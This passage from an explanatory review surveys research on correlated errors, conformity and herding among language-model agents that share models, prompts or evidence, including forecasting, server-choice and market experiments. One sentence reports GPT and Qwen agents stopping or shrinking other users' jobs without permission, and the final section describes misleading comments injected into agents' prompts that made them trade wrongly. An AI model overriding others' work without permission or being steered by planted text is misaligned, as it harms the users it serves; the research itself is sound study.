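To make agents more independent on such questions, a user layer has to change the question-specific error. Raising the temperature adds variety only to the last part, and it changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Giving each of five agents a different method for breaking a problem into steps reduced the team's error by 4.6% and the variance of the question-specific part by 10%. The improvement in team error was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing six prompt changes,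 and the five agents also ran on different models. Still, instructions that assign different methods are more promising than ones that only change an agent's tone.

Teams that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average team using only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. Owners who care only about accuracy therefore have a reason to choose the same model, even if their choices make the population less varied.

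### What separate models still share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different models, using answers from more than 350. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. These are rates of agreement, so they can't be compared directly with the correlations above.

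Models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that trend continues, switching to another model will add less independence as models improve.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same tendency among models that judge other models' work. Ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among accurate frontier models, including those from different providers. In a smaller test, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family shared as many errors with the judge as one from the same family.

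Different answers aren't a reliable sign of independence either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that comparing the meaning of models' outputs, as the studies of open-ended answers did, is not enough to show whether the models will fail independently.

Some of the high correlations need more careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a cited 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But the error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so errors can be correlated even when forecasts are independent. If half of the events happen, and two forecasters' estimates vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation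 of 20 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to show how shared judgement might affect applicants. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random, had it rank the applicants for the same job description, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas random rankings would have excluded 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the exclusions were errors.

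### Earlier evidence on adapting a shared model

Before most users adapted models with prompts, developers adapted them with further training. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether the method of adaptation affects how often different systems fail the same person. They divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, both would fail 1% of people by chance, so an observed rate of 3% gives a ratio of 3.

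In one experiment, the systems had to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were built on the image model CLIP by *probing*, which leaves the shared weights unchanged and trains a simple classifier on the model's internal features. Others used *fine-tuning*, which retrains all the weights. Probing led to more shared failures than fine-tuning, both here and in a second experiment with a language model, which compared groups rather than individuals. But a method that changed only 0.08% of the language model's weights did about as well as retraining all of them.

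Systems trained from scratch on the photographs, with no shared model, unexpectedly had the most failures in common. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these systems learned the peculiarities of that one collection, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others from this. In this case, sharing a narrow dataset seems to have led to more common failures than sharing a model did.

It isn't clear what this implies for user layers. Prompting, like probing, leaves the weights unchanged, but a prompt changes how the model processes an input, while a probe only reads the result. The experiments suggest that the size of an adaptation predicts its effect poorly.

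### Many readings of one document

Bara's study of pooled reports examines the errors that remain when agents read the same evidence. A small Claude model read invented memos about companies and estimated each company's revenue, which averaged 500 across companies. An estimate could be wrong because the memo's figures were slightly off, because every agent tended to misread the memo in the same way, or because one agent made a mistake of its own.

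The measured variances of these three parts were about 2,520, 3,670 and 1,440, so a single reading has a typical error of about 87. Averaging more readings of the same memo reduces only the last part, so by our calculation the error can't fall below about 79. If the agents had misread independently, averaging could have reduced it to 50, the error in the memo itself.

Bara concludes that different prompts cannot remove errors common to all readings. This is true by definition in the equations, because an error that some prompt removes is not common to all readings. In practice, it matters how much error remains common when prompts differ, but the experiment didn't measure this because every agent had the same prompt. Many of the mistakes came from unreliable arithmetic, so an instruction to write out each calculation might well have reduced them.

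Reading different memos helped far more. With 16 reports from 16 separate memos about the same company, the typical error was 23.5, close to the 22 we would expect from fully independent reports. Although the same model read every memo, it made different mistakes on different memos, and these largely cancelled out. Private evidence can therefore remove some of the error that comes from shared weights, but it can't remove a bias that affects every document, such as the model's average underestimate of about 11.

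### Giving agents different documents

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested private evidence on real forecasting questions. Their argument starts by splitting an agent's error between the documents everyone reads and the ones only it reads:

error_i = r × (error from shared documents) + (1 − r) × (error from private documents)

Here r is the weight on the shared documents. If the two kinds of error are equally variable and unrelated, and different agents' private errors are also unrelated, the correlation between two agents is

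ρ = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²)

This is 1 when agents rely only on shared documents, 0.5 when they weight shared documents and private information equally, and 0.1 when shared documents get a quarter of the weight.

Private evidence can thus weaken the population's reaction to shared news, which level differences can't do. Agents that give half their weight to private documents react half as strongly to the shared ones, so the variance of their common movement falls to a quarter. But β stays the same if agents read private documents and still give the shared ones full weight.

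Li and colleagues also allow for private errors that are correlated because the agents share a model. The benefit is then proportional to 1 − γ, where γ is the correlation between the private errors. It disappears only if γ is 1, and Bara's 16 memos suggest that γ can be quite low when the documents are really separate.

In the experiment, three agents with the same model (GPT-5.4-mini) and the same prompt made forecasts on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each question came with up to 20 documents. All three agents read the same half, and the researchers divided the rest among them. The agents each made a forecast, exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, and then forecast again.

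One question was whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30. Two agents put the probability at 97% because they counted an August summit that had already taken place. The third, whose private documents treated the summit as over, put it at 3%. After the exchange, the other two lowered their estimates to 7% and 8%, and no further meeting took place.

The researchers scored forecasts by the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Agents with private documents scored 0.165, and agents that all read everything scored 0.182. On a second set of 231 questions, the scores were 0.221 and 0.243, respectively.

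The theory doesn't explain this improvement, however. It predicts that dividing the documents is better than having every agent read the same 13 or so, the number each agent read in the divided group. But by the same equations, three agents that all read the full 20 should do better still, with a variance 20% lower than the divided group's, and they did worse. Perhaps one vivid document misled all three at once, as seems to have happened in some of the published examples.

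How the agents communicated also mattered. When all three read all the documents but exchanged only arguments, without probabilities, they scored 0.165 on the Polymarket questions, the same as the group with private documents. On the second set of questions, private documents still gave a clear advantage. The agents that shared all the documents and exchanged probabilities were a weak comparison group, because always forecasting the average rate of "yes" would have scored 0.178 on the first set and 0.229 on the second.

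Before any exchange, agents disagreed about as much when they read the same documents as when each read its own private documents, but for different reasons. With private documents, 72% of the disagreement remained at temperature zero, which removes the randomness of sampling. Agents can learn from one another when their disagreement comes from documents rather than sampling noise.

### A new viewpoint or new facts

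Much of what owners write gives an agent a new viewpoint without telling it anything new about the question. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested this in *Prompting for Policy* by giving GPT-4o 2,368 economist personas and having each one complete 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. In each round, every persona received the same press release and economic data.

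For inflation in the current year, the personas' forecasts had a typical standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 among the human forecasters. In a typical round, at least half of the personas gave exactly the same number. The personas were no more accurate than GPT-4o without a persona. The comparison with human forecasters exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Iadisernia and Camassa kept only neutral personas with expertise in European monetary policy. The humans could also draw on their own data and models, so they had different facts as well as different viewpoints.

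A viewpoint can help when it changes what an agent looks for. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared twelve prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of a proof, with twelve runs of the best single prompt. On two open models, the varied prompts produced less correlated votes and more accurate verdicts. Merging all twelve into one long prompt was no better than using a basic prompt. The agents all had the same proof, but an instruction to check one part of it can lead an agent to notice a fact that the others overlook. The same could be true of an agent whose owner tells it to read the footnotes in a company's accounts first.

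Most trading agents' private files probably contain facts about the owner, such as when they need the money and how much they can afford to lose. Those facts can change how the agent trades, and even how it responds to news, but they give it no new evidence about what a share is worth. If the shared model misreads a company's accounts, agents with thousands of owners are likely to start from the same mistake. An owner who runs a shop and notices that a supplier's deliveries keep arriving late can give their agent evidence that other agents don't have.

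Agents that collect their own evidence may still end up with the same documents, because they can run the same search and read the same top results. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends that researchers who test groups of agents report how much the agents' evidence overlaps, as well as how varied their models are.

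## What happens to user differences when agents interact

In most of the experiments so far, agents had little effect on one another. But agents with different owners may compete for something scarce, and then even a meaningless difference between two of them can be useful. They may also read what the others write, and differences that matter to their owners can then disappear.

### When identical agents collide

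Suppose two agents each need to run a job on one of two servers, and each server can take only one job. Neither agent can see the other's choice. If they share a model and a prompt, each picks server A with the same probability p, and they end up on different servers with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most 50%, when p is one half. If the model always picks A, the agents collide every time. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination problem, because the agents do best when they act differently.

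Random numbers can help two agents choose differently. If each agent receives its own random number between 0 and 1 and picks A when the number is below 0.5 and B otherwise, they choose differently half the time, even on a model that would otherwise always choose A. Labels can make them choose differently every time, for example if the agents are numbered 1 and 2 and the model sends odd numbers to A and even numbers to B. The random number or label only has to differ between the agents and affect the model's choice, and it contains nothing about the owners' aims.

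*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with groups of nine agents. Each agent had one job and one last chance to finish it before a deadline. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. Server A had recently recovered from a failure. The status report still listed it as down, but every agent saw a record of a successful request there. The agents each chose a server at the same time. Their instructions were to finish their own jobs and included no goal for the group.

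A group of nine agents can finish eight jobs if, for example, seven choose A and two choose B, but only six if all nine choose A. Having everyone choose A isn't in the agents' own interest either, because an agent that joins eight others at A has a 67% chance of getting in, while it would be certain of a place at B. If all nine choose independently with the same probability, they can expect to finish at most 7.40 jobs, by each choosing A about 74% of the time.

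The researchers ran 24 groups of nine agents in each of three conditions. The agents in a group saw no number, all saw the same random number, or each saw a different one. The prompt didn't explain what the number was for. The table shows the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | One common number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
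| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns use the same set of prompts, grouped differently. Sol sent 74% of its requests to A with common numbers and 73% with different ones, so checking the agents one at a time wouldn't have revealed a difference between the conditions. If the agents had chosen independently, 74% would have been almost exactly the best share to send to A, and they would have finished about 7.4 jobs. But with a common number, every agent in 17 of the 24 Sol groups chose A, and most agents in the other seven chose B, which had room for two.

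Sol seems to have used the number as a threshold. In a related test, none of the 150 agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, while 44 of the 66 with a higher number did. The number didn't affect Haiku's choices. Its agents spread out only when an instruction told those with a number below 0.22 to choose B. That instruction raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because about half of the Luna agents that were free to choose also chose B. So a difference between two prompts separates the agents only if the model's decision depends on it, and models vary in which differences they respond to.

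Telling agents about the competition was less useful. When Haiku's agents were told that nine jobs were competing, they all still chose A. In an earlier experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, a warning that other drivers might follow the same advice led agents to change their routes in the same way, so the congestion persisted. An owner who adds "avoid the crowd" to an agent's instructions may gain little if thousands of other owners add the same line.

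Shared information can also keep agents acting alike over time. In a test with 16 agents on Luna, two servers, A and B, worked throughout, and every agent could see how many requests each server had received. In all 12 groups, every agent first went to A, the ten that A turned away all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. When the researchers hid the counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

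Acting alike causes a loss only when the agents ask for more than the chosen server can handle in time. When Haiku's agents had six jobs waiting instead of nine, or a second chance to submit, they still all chose server A and lost nothing.

The number was the only difference between agents in these groups. Agents with real owners also differ in their deadlines, budgets and past experience. Any of these might separate them in the same way, but Ezaki and colleagues didn't test this.

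### Agents that learn

In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove that agents that learn from experience may still not learn to act differently from one another. Their theorem concerns agents that start with identical parameters, play a symmetric anti-coordination game, and learn by gradient steps, which are small changes to their parameters in the direction that increases their reward.

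The two-server example shows why such agents can get stuck. Let one agent choose A with probability p and the other with probability q. They choose different servers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Raising p changes this probability at a rate of 1 − 2q, and raising q changes it at a rate of 1 − 2p. If both start at 0.8, both rates are −0.6, so p and q fall by the same amount and stay equal until they reach 0.5. Both rates are then zero, so learning stops while the agents still collide half the time. If they start at 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the rates are +0.02 and −0.02, and the gap widens with every step until one agent always chooses A and the other always chooses B.

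In this example, any initial difference is enough, given time. Karuturi and colleagues derive a minimum difference in the agents' architecture below which the agents stay trapped.

The theorem doesn't directly describe agents like OpenClaw's, whose weights stay fixed while they run. Even learning agents would diverge if each updated on its own random experiences instead of the exact average. Memory might also make agents with fixed weights diverge. If two agents happen to use different servers once, and each saves a note of what worked, they may keep using different servers.

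### A shared habit among different customers

Agents can decide in the same way even when their owners want different things. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents bought meals or hired contractors from businesses' agents. No customer's order contained everything in another's, yet with every model tested, the agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. In the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 agents hiring contractors accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

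Taking the first offer hurts a customer only if another offer is better. But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the net value customers got from their purchases fell by 4% on GPT-4o, 44% on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% on Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers.

The customers' requests determined what their agents looked for, but apparently had little effect on how the agents responded to an offer. A business that replied quickly could therefore win customers with very different tastes. The order of search results didn't sway the strongest models in the same way. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, these models chose each about equally often. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Telling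 an agent to wait for three offers might also be enough to stop it from taking the first one, since the instruction specifies what the owner wants it to do.

### When agents read one another

Agents that see one another's choices can become more alike than their instructions made them. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a naming game. In every round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and knows nothing about the rest of the population. To simulate thousands of agents with less compute, the researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

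GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had almost no preference before their first encounter, but "African" won in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large group, leaving the model's own tendency to determine the result. That tendency includes how the model reacts to a memory in which both words appear.

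Testing a single agent doesn't reveal that tendency. Four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but populations of agents built on two of them settled on "her" and the other two on "his". Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Large Llama populations, however, often failed to agree on either "old" or "young".

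The game rewards agents for matching, so most groups agree, as expected. More surprisingly, large groups of agents built on one model keep agreeing on the same word. The agents had no personas or owners, so Flint and colleagues couldn't show what happens to differences introduced by users' instructions.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues started their agents with different opinions and didn't reward agreement. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from gun laws to cats and dogs. At each step, one agent saw a list of every other agent's current opinion and stated which opinion it supported. It had no memory, even of its own previous answer.

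One formula fitted almost all the results. Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. An agent then chooses A with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(k(m + h)))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The constant k is how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is its own leaning toward A.

With k = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses A 60% of the time when the other agents are evenly divided, but only 4% of the time when 95% of them support B. A population that starts with that majority will therefore stay with B for a very long time, even though every member leans toward A. If h is 0.3 instead, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 77% of the time, and this leaning is strong enough to bring the whole population to A.

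By this analysis, a majority could keep its opinion against the model's own leaning on more than 60% of the topics for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Simulations that started from such majorities matched the formula's predictions well. Temporarily adding agents that never changed their opinion could also have a lasting effect. On one question about gender, the researchers added 35 such agents to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after those agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents made no lasting difference.

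If we give each agent its own h, the formula can also suggest what would happen to differences between owners. Suppose k is still 2, and the owners' instructions give half the agents a leaning of 0.1 toward A and the other half an equal leaning toward B. In an evenly divided group, agents follow their owner's side 60% of the time. But by our calculation, the even division doesn't last. Once chance puts one side slightly ahead, both camps move toward it, until about 98% of one camp and 97% of the other support the same opinion. In this model, differences between owners can keep the group evenly divided only if they are strong enough that agents follow their owner's side more than about 85% of the time when the others are evenly split.

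Owners can still affect the outcome in such a population, because their agents' starting opinions help determine which side wins. Once the agents agree, that influence shows in their shared opinion rather than in differences between them.

Real agents may conform less than this. The prompt that De Marzo and colleagues used contained almost nothing except other agents' opinions, so the agents had no reasons, owner or stakes that might lead them to resist the majority. An agent with a file about its owner's views has more information to base its position on, and if it were told never to change that position, it would resemble the 35 visitors.

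### Designs that keep differences

Agents usually exchange arguments as well as opinions in discussions. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), small groups of agents, usually three with assigned personas, discussed a research topic and wrote one proposal together. In the ordinary format, each agent read everything the others had said before it spoke. For each of 20 topics, 50 groups worked separately, mostly using DeepSeek-V3.

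The researchers measured the variety of the groups' final proposals with the Vendi score, which uses the similarity between texts to estimate the effective number of different ideas in a collection. A low score means that separate groups ended up with similar proposals, not that agents within a group agreed with one another. Within a discussion, the spread of ideas increased from round to round, even as the group settled on a general direction.

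Group structure seemed to matter more than the agents' assigned personas. Among agents without a leader, senior or junior personas explained 6% of the variance in scores, and the tone of the instructions explained 2%. In a separate experiment, whether the group had a leader explained 42%. The average score within a topic was 3.1 for groups of equals and 2.3 for groups with a leader who assigned directions. Agents under a leader often began by agreeing with the previous speaker and almost never by disagreeing.

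However, the comparison depends on how the proposals are counted. When Chen and colleagues pooled proposals from all 20 topics, groups with a leader scored higher than the groups of equals (6.9 versus 5.6), so it is hard to say in general that a leader reduces variety.

A common remedy for conformity is to have everyone write down a view before reading anyone else's. In these experiments, writing first made the early contributions more varied, but not the final proposals. With senior personas, the average score fell from 3.13 to 2.67, and it fell on all 20 topics. With student personas, it hardly changed.

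These results may be compatible. If the first speaker steers a discussion, separate groups can go in different directions by luck. Combining three independent drafts averages out some of this luck, so a group's proposal may be closer to those of other groups on the same model. Writing drafts before discussion could therefore preserve differences within a group while reducing them between groups. It still seems sensible for owners whose agents each make their own decision, since they care mainly about differences within the group.

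Another design put the agents into new random subgroups each round and let them read only what their own subgroup had written. This kept more criticism going later in the discussion. Hiding agents' conclusions from one another may also help. Among the forecasting agents described earlier, those that read the same documents and exchanged only arguments did better than those that also exchanged probabilities.

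Mixing models increased variety in some groups. When the three agents in a group of experts ran on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the variety score within a topic rose from 2.2 to 2.9. Groups of students showed no gain in a test on five topics, but their score rose from 2.75 to 3.40 in a test on all 20. Users can choose their own agent's model, but usually not the models other people's agents run on.

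### The cost of separate agents

Preserving differences isn't always good for the users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that acted for all the users. The users wanted different things but depended on the same limited resource. In separate settings, researchers shared a budget for running jobs overnight, programmers needed their changes tested and merged before a release, and urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The agents in the teams below could message one another, and the figures are percentages of the best achievable result.

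| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Release queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

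Part of the problem with the overnight budget was that many agents never acted. In teams with four users, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted. With sixteen users, only 10% and 25% did. Although the agents had separate owners with separate jobs, most responded to a larger team in the same way, by doing nothing. Other behavior varied by model. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 agents never did.

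The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having separate agents, because the coordinator saw every user's request, while each agent in a team started with only its own user's. At the clinic, the gap between the team and the coordinator was much larger when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team succeeded in 57% of those cases and the coordinator in 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 93% and 97%.

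Separate agents could also close the gap with better instructions. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, compared with the coordinator's 84%. The agents did better because they all received the same text. For the overnight budget, the researchers added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. These teams beat the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.

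A coordinator's mistake can affect every user at once, whereas separate agents might make some different mistakes. These experiments didn't measure this disadvantage. Colleagues who share a budget may accept the risk, but rival investors presumably wouldn't want one agent to decide which of them gets to sell first.

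## Herding in markets among people, older algorithms and language models

Rival investors who each run their own agent can still sell on the same afternoon. Economists use the term herding for many market participants trading in the same direction at once, and they studied it in people and simple trading programs long before language models could trade. An owner's instructions could do more about some of the causes they found than about others.

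### Copying, common news and forced sales

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and anyone can buy or sell it at 50. Traders act one at a time. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier traders did. If the first two buy, the third can infer that both had tips to buy. Even if the third trader's own tip is to sell, it cancels only one of theirs, which leaves a 70% chance that the share is worth 100, so the third trader buys too. Everyone after that buys for the same reason, so their trades reveal nothing about their tips.

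We calculate that such a crowd settles on the wrong trade about 16% of the time if traders follow their own tip whenever the evidence is evenly balanced. Traders who used only their own tips would each be wrong more often, 30% of the time, but they wouldn't all be wrong together.

Traders have much less reason to copy each other when the price adjusts after each trade. If a dealer raises the price to 70 after the first purchase, a second trader with a bad tip values the share at 50 and sells. Copying is then profitable only when traders know something that the price doesn't yet reflect.

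Copying is probably the easiest cause of herding for a user layer to interrupt. An agent that acts on its own evidence adds new information to the record, which later traders can use. Its owner could tell it to do this or give it better evidence. In the example, if the third trader's bad tip came from a source that is right 90% of the time, the chance that the share is worth 100 would fall to 38%, and the third trader would sell.

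Traders can also move together without imitating one another, because they read the same news and draw the same conclusion. Economists sometimes call this "spurious herding". Instructions help here only if they change how strongly, or in which direction, agents respond to the news (see the earlier equation for agents' actions).

Forced selling is another cause of herding. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied August 2007, when many quantitative hedge funds, which pick shares by computer from patterns in past data, suddenly lost money at the same time. The funds held similar portfolios, often financed with borrowed money. Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash. Its trades moved prices against other funds with the same positions, and their losses made them sell too.

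A cautious persona does little to help an agent whose broker is demanding cash. The owner's finances matter more, since an agent with no loans and unusual holdings can wait while others sell. Instructions can still help if they come early enough, such as an early instruction not to borrow.

### How one agent can stop or start a cascade

Small differences between agents can matter a lot when each one's action triggers the next. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example with 100 people who might join a riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the crowd's average threshold is almost the same, but nobody follows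 the first rioter.

The same could happen with agents that sell once enough others have sold. A trading agent would more likely watch the price than count sellers, but the chain reaction would be the same if each sale lowered the price enough to trigger another. One owner could start or stop a sell-off by setting a slightly higher or lower price at which their agent sells.

More variety in agents' thresholds isn't always safer. Suppose each agent in a large population sells once a certain share of the others have sold, and this threshold averages 25%. If every agent's threshold is exactly 25%, nobody sells first. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, we calculate that selling stops at about 4% of agents. With a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone sells. The wider spread adds a few more agents with very low thresholds, and their sales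 are enough to set off the rest.

Identical agents have a different weakness, because a shock that makes a quarter of them sell would make all the others sell at once. Earlier, a population's sales rose gradually as headlines got worse because its agents sold at different levels, but those agents ignored one another. When each sale triggers more sales, the same differences can keep a chain of sales going where it would otherwise stop.

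### Personal settings on one shared rule

Target-date funds are an older case of many people using one rule with a personal setting. Each fund divides a saver's money between stocks and bonds according to the expected year of retirement. The typical fund holds 80% to 90% in stocks until 25 years before that year, then gradually reduces the share to between 30% and 40% ten years after it. Together with similar "balanced" funds, target-date funds grew from less than $8 billion in 2000 to nearly $6 trillion by 2021, or roughly 22% of the money in US mutual funds. Parker, Schoar and Sun studied this growth's effect on the market in a working paper, *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics* (2020, revised 2022).

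When stocks rise faster than bonds, a fund with a target mix of the two ends up with too much in stocks and has to sell some. After stocks beat bonds by 20%, a fund that aims for 50% in stocks has to move 4.5% of its portfolio into bonds. By the same arithmetic, a younger saver's fund that aims for 90% moves about 1.5%, and a retired person's fund that aims for 35% moves about 4.3%. So the retirement date changes how much a fund sells, but every fund that holds both assets sells some stocks.

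Millions of savers thus respond to a common input in the same direction, which seems to steady the market. Many other investors put money into stock funds after prices rise, and Parker and colleagues estimate that target-date funds offset about 20% of these flows in mutual funds. Stocks that target-date funds owned more of had slightly lower returns when the market did well, as we'd expect if the funds were selling them. The effect on the market as a whole is too small to detect. A larger effect could have drawbacks, because the funds would dampen the market's response to news about companies' dividends as well as to passing moods.

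Risk settings on trading agents may work like retirement dates. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, model agents that interpret the market in similar ways but differ in their aversion to risk. If we leave out trading costs and borrowing limits, each agent's position in their model is

position = forecast return / (risk aversion × expected variance)

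If the agents share a forecast and it turns negative, they all bet against the stock, though the cautious ones bet less. If a shock makes them all expect four times the variance, each cuts its position by three quarters, whatever its owner's risk setting. Qiu and Han suggest that calm periods could therefore lead agents to build large positions that they later cut together. They present this as a hypothesis to test in simulations.

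Savers in Chile did disturb prices when many of them followed the same advice. Workers there save for retirement in individual accounts and can move their money between five funds, from A, which holds the most stocks, to E, which holds almost only bonds. In 2011 a firm called Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded") began telling subscribers when to switch between A and E, for about $20 a year. *Coordinated Noise Trading* (Da, Larrain and colleagues, 2016) examined the firm's first 15 recommendations.

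Once the firm had become popular, a single email could lead savers to move $1 billion to $5 billion, or 10% to 20% of a fund's assets. Moving $2.5 billion meant buying or selling about $395 million of Chilean shares in a market with a daily turnover of $205 million. Share prices moved by around 1% in the direction of the advice on the first day, then fully reversed within 15 trading days. This suggests that the advice contained little information about the shares' value. Savers who followed the advice from the fifth recommendation, when it first attracted wide attention, did worse than if they had stayed in either fund.

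As with target-date funds, differences between savers changed the size of the response but not its direction. When the advice was to move into stocks, fund A typically grew by 4% from the inflow, but at one pension company whose customers had an average age of 24, it grew by almost 12%.

Three things seem to explain why one common response calmed the market and the other disturbed it:

- **Direction.** Target-date funds sell what has just risen. The Chilean firm tended to recommend stocks after a good week for stocks, although past returns explained only a small part of its choices.
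- **Size.** A target-date fund trades just enough to restore its target, so a small price change leads to a small trade. The Chilean advice was to move everything.
- **Timing.** Some target-date funds adjust within a day, but others take a month or two. The Chilean savers all got the same email, and most of them acted within days.

Price sensitivity probably doesn't explain it. Parker and colleagues' estimates imply that buying 1% of a company's shares raises the price by about 3%, though they think this is too high because other funds trade in the same direction. The corresponding figure for Chile is about 2%.

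Rules meant to slow the switching may have made it worse. A Chilean fund could process switches worth at most 5% of its assets per day, and it served requests in the order they arrived, so anyone who expected a rush had a reason to switch early. *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (Da, Larrain and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, concludes that trading restrictions made the flows worse. The pension companies protected themselves by holding more cash, which probably lowers savers' returns in the long run.

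An AI model that gives a million owners the same advice on the same morning would resemble the Chilean email more than the target-date rule. The owners' risk settings would make some trades larger than others, but they would stop the price from moving only if they also spread the trades out over time or made some agents trade the other way.

### Language models that read the same commentary

The experiments by Ross and colleagues, which also provided the earlier estimate of the risk floor, are the most direct test of common news with language models. More capable models traded more alike, whoever made them. Capability and shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the differences between pairs of models, depending on the measure of capability. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

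Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market for one share. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. In each run, copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The agents saw the price, their own holdings and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. Ross and colleagues measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

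The tracking error shrank as language models replaced more of the random traders. With only language models in the market, it was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively on mispricing, buying about 1.5 shares for each dollar the share was underpriced. Agents that all act alike can therefore make prices more accurate when the information they share is right.

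Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in every round, all claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. After the true value rose to $120, an agent that believed this would value the share at $92 to $96. With the price still near $100, it would sell when it should buy. In a market made up only of language models, tracking error reached five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time. With eight neutral comments instead, all three models always traded in the right direction.

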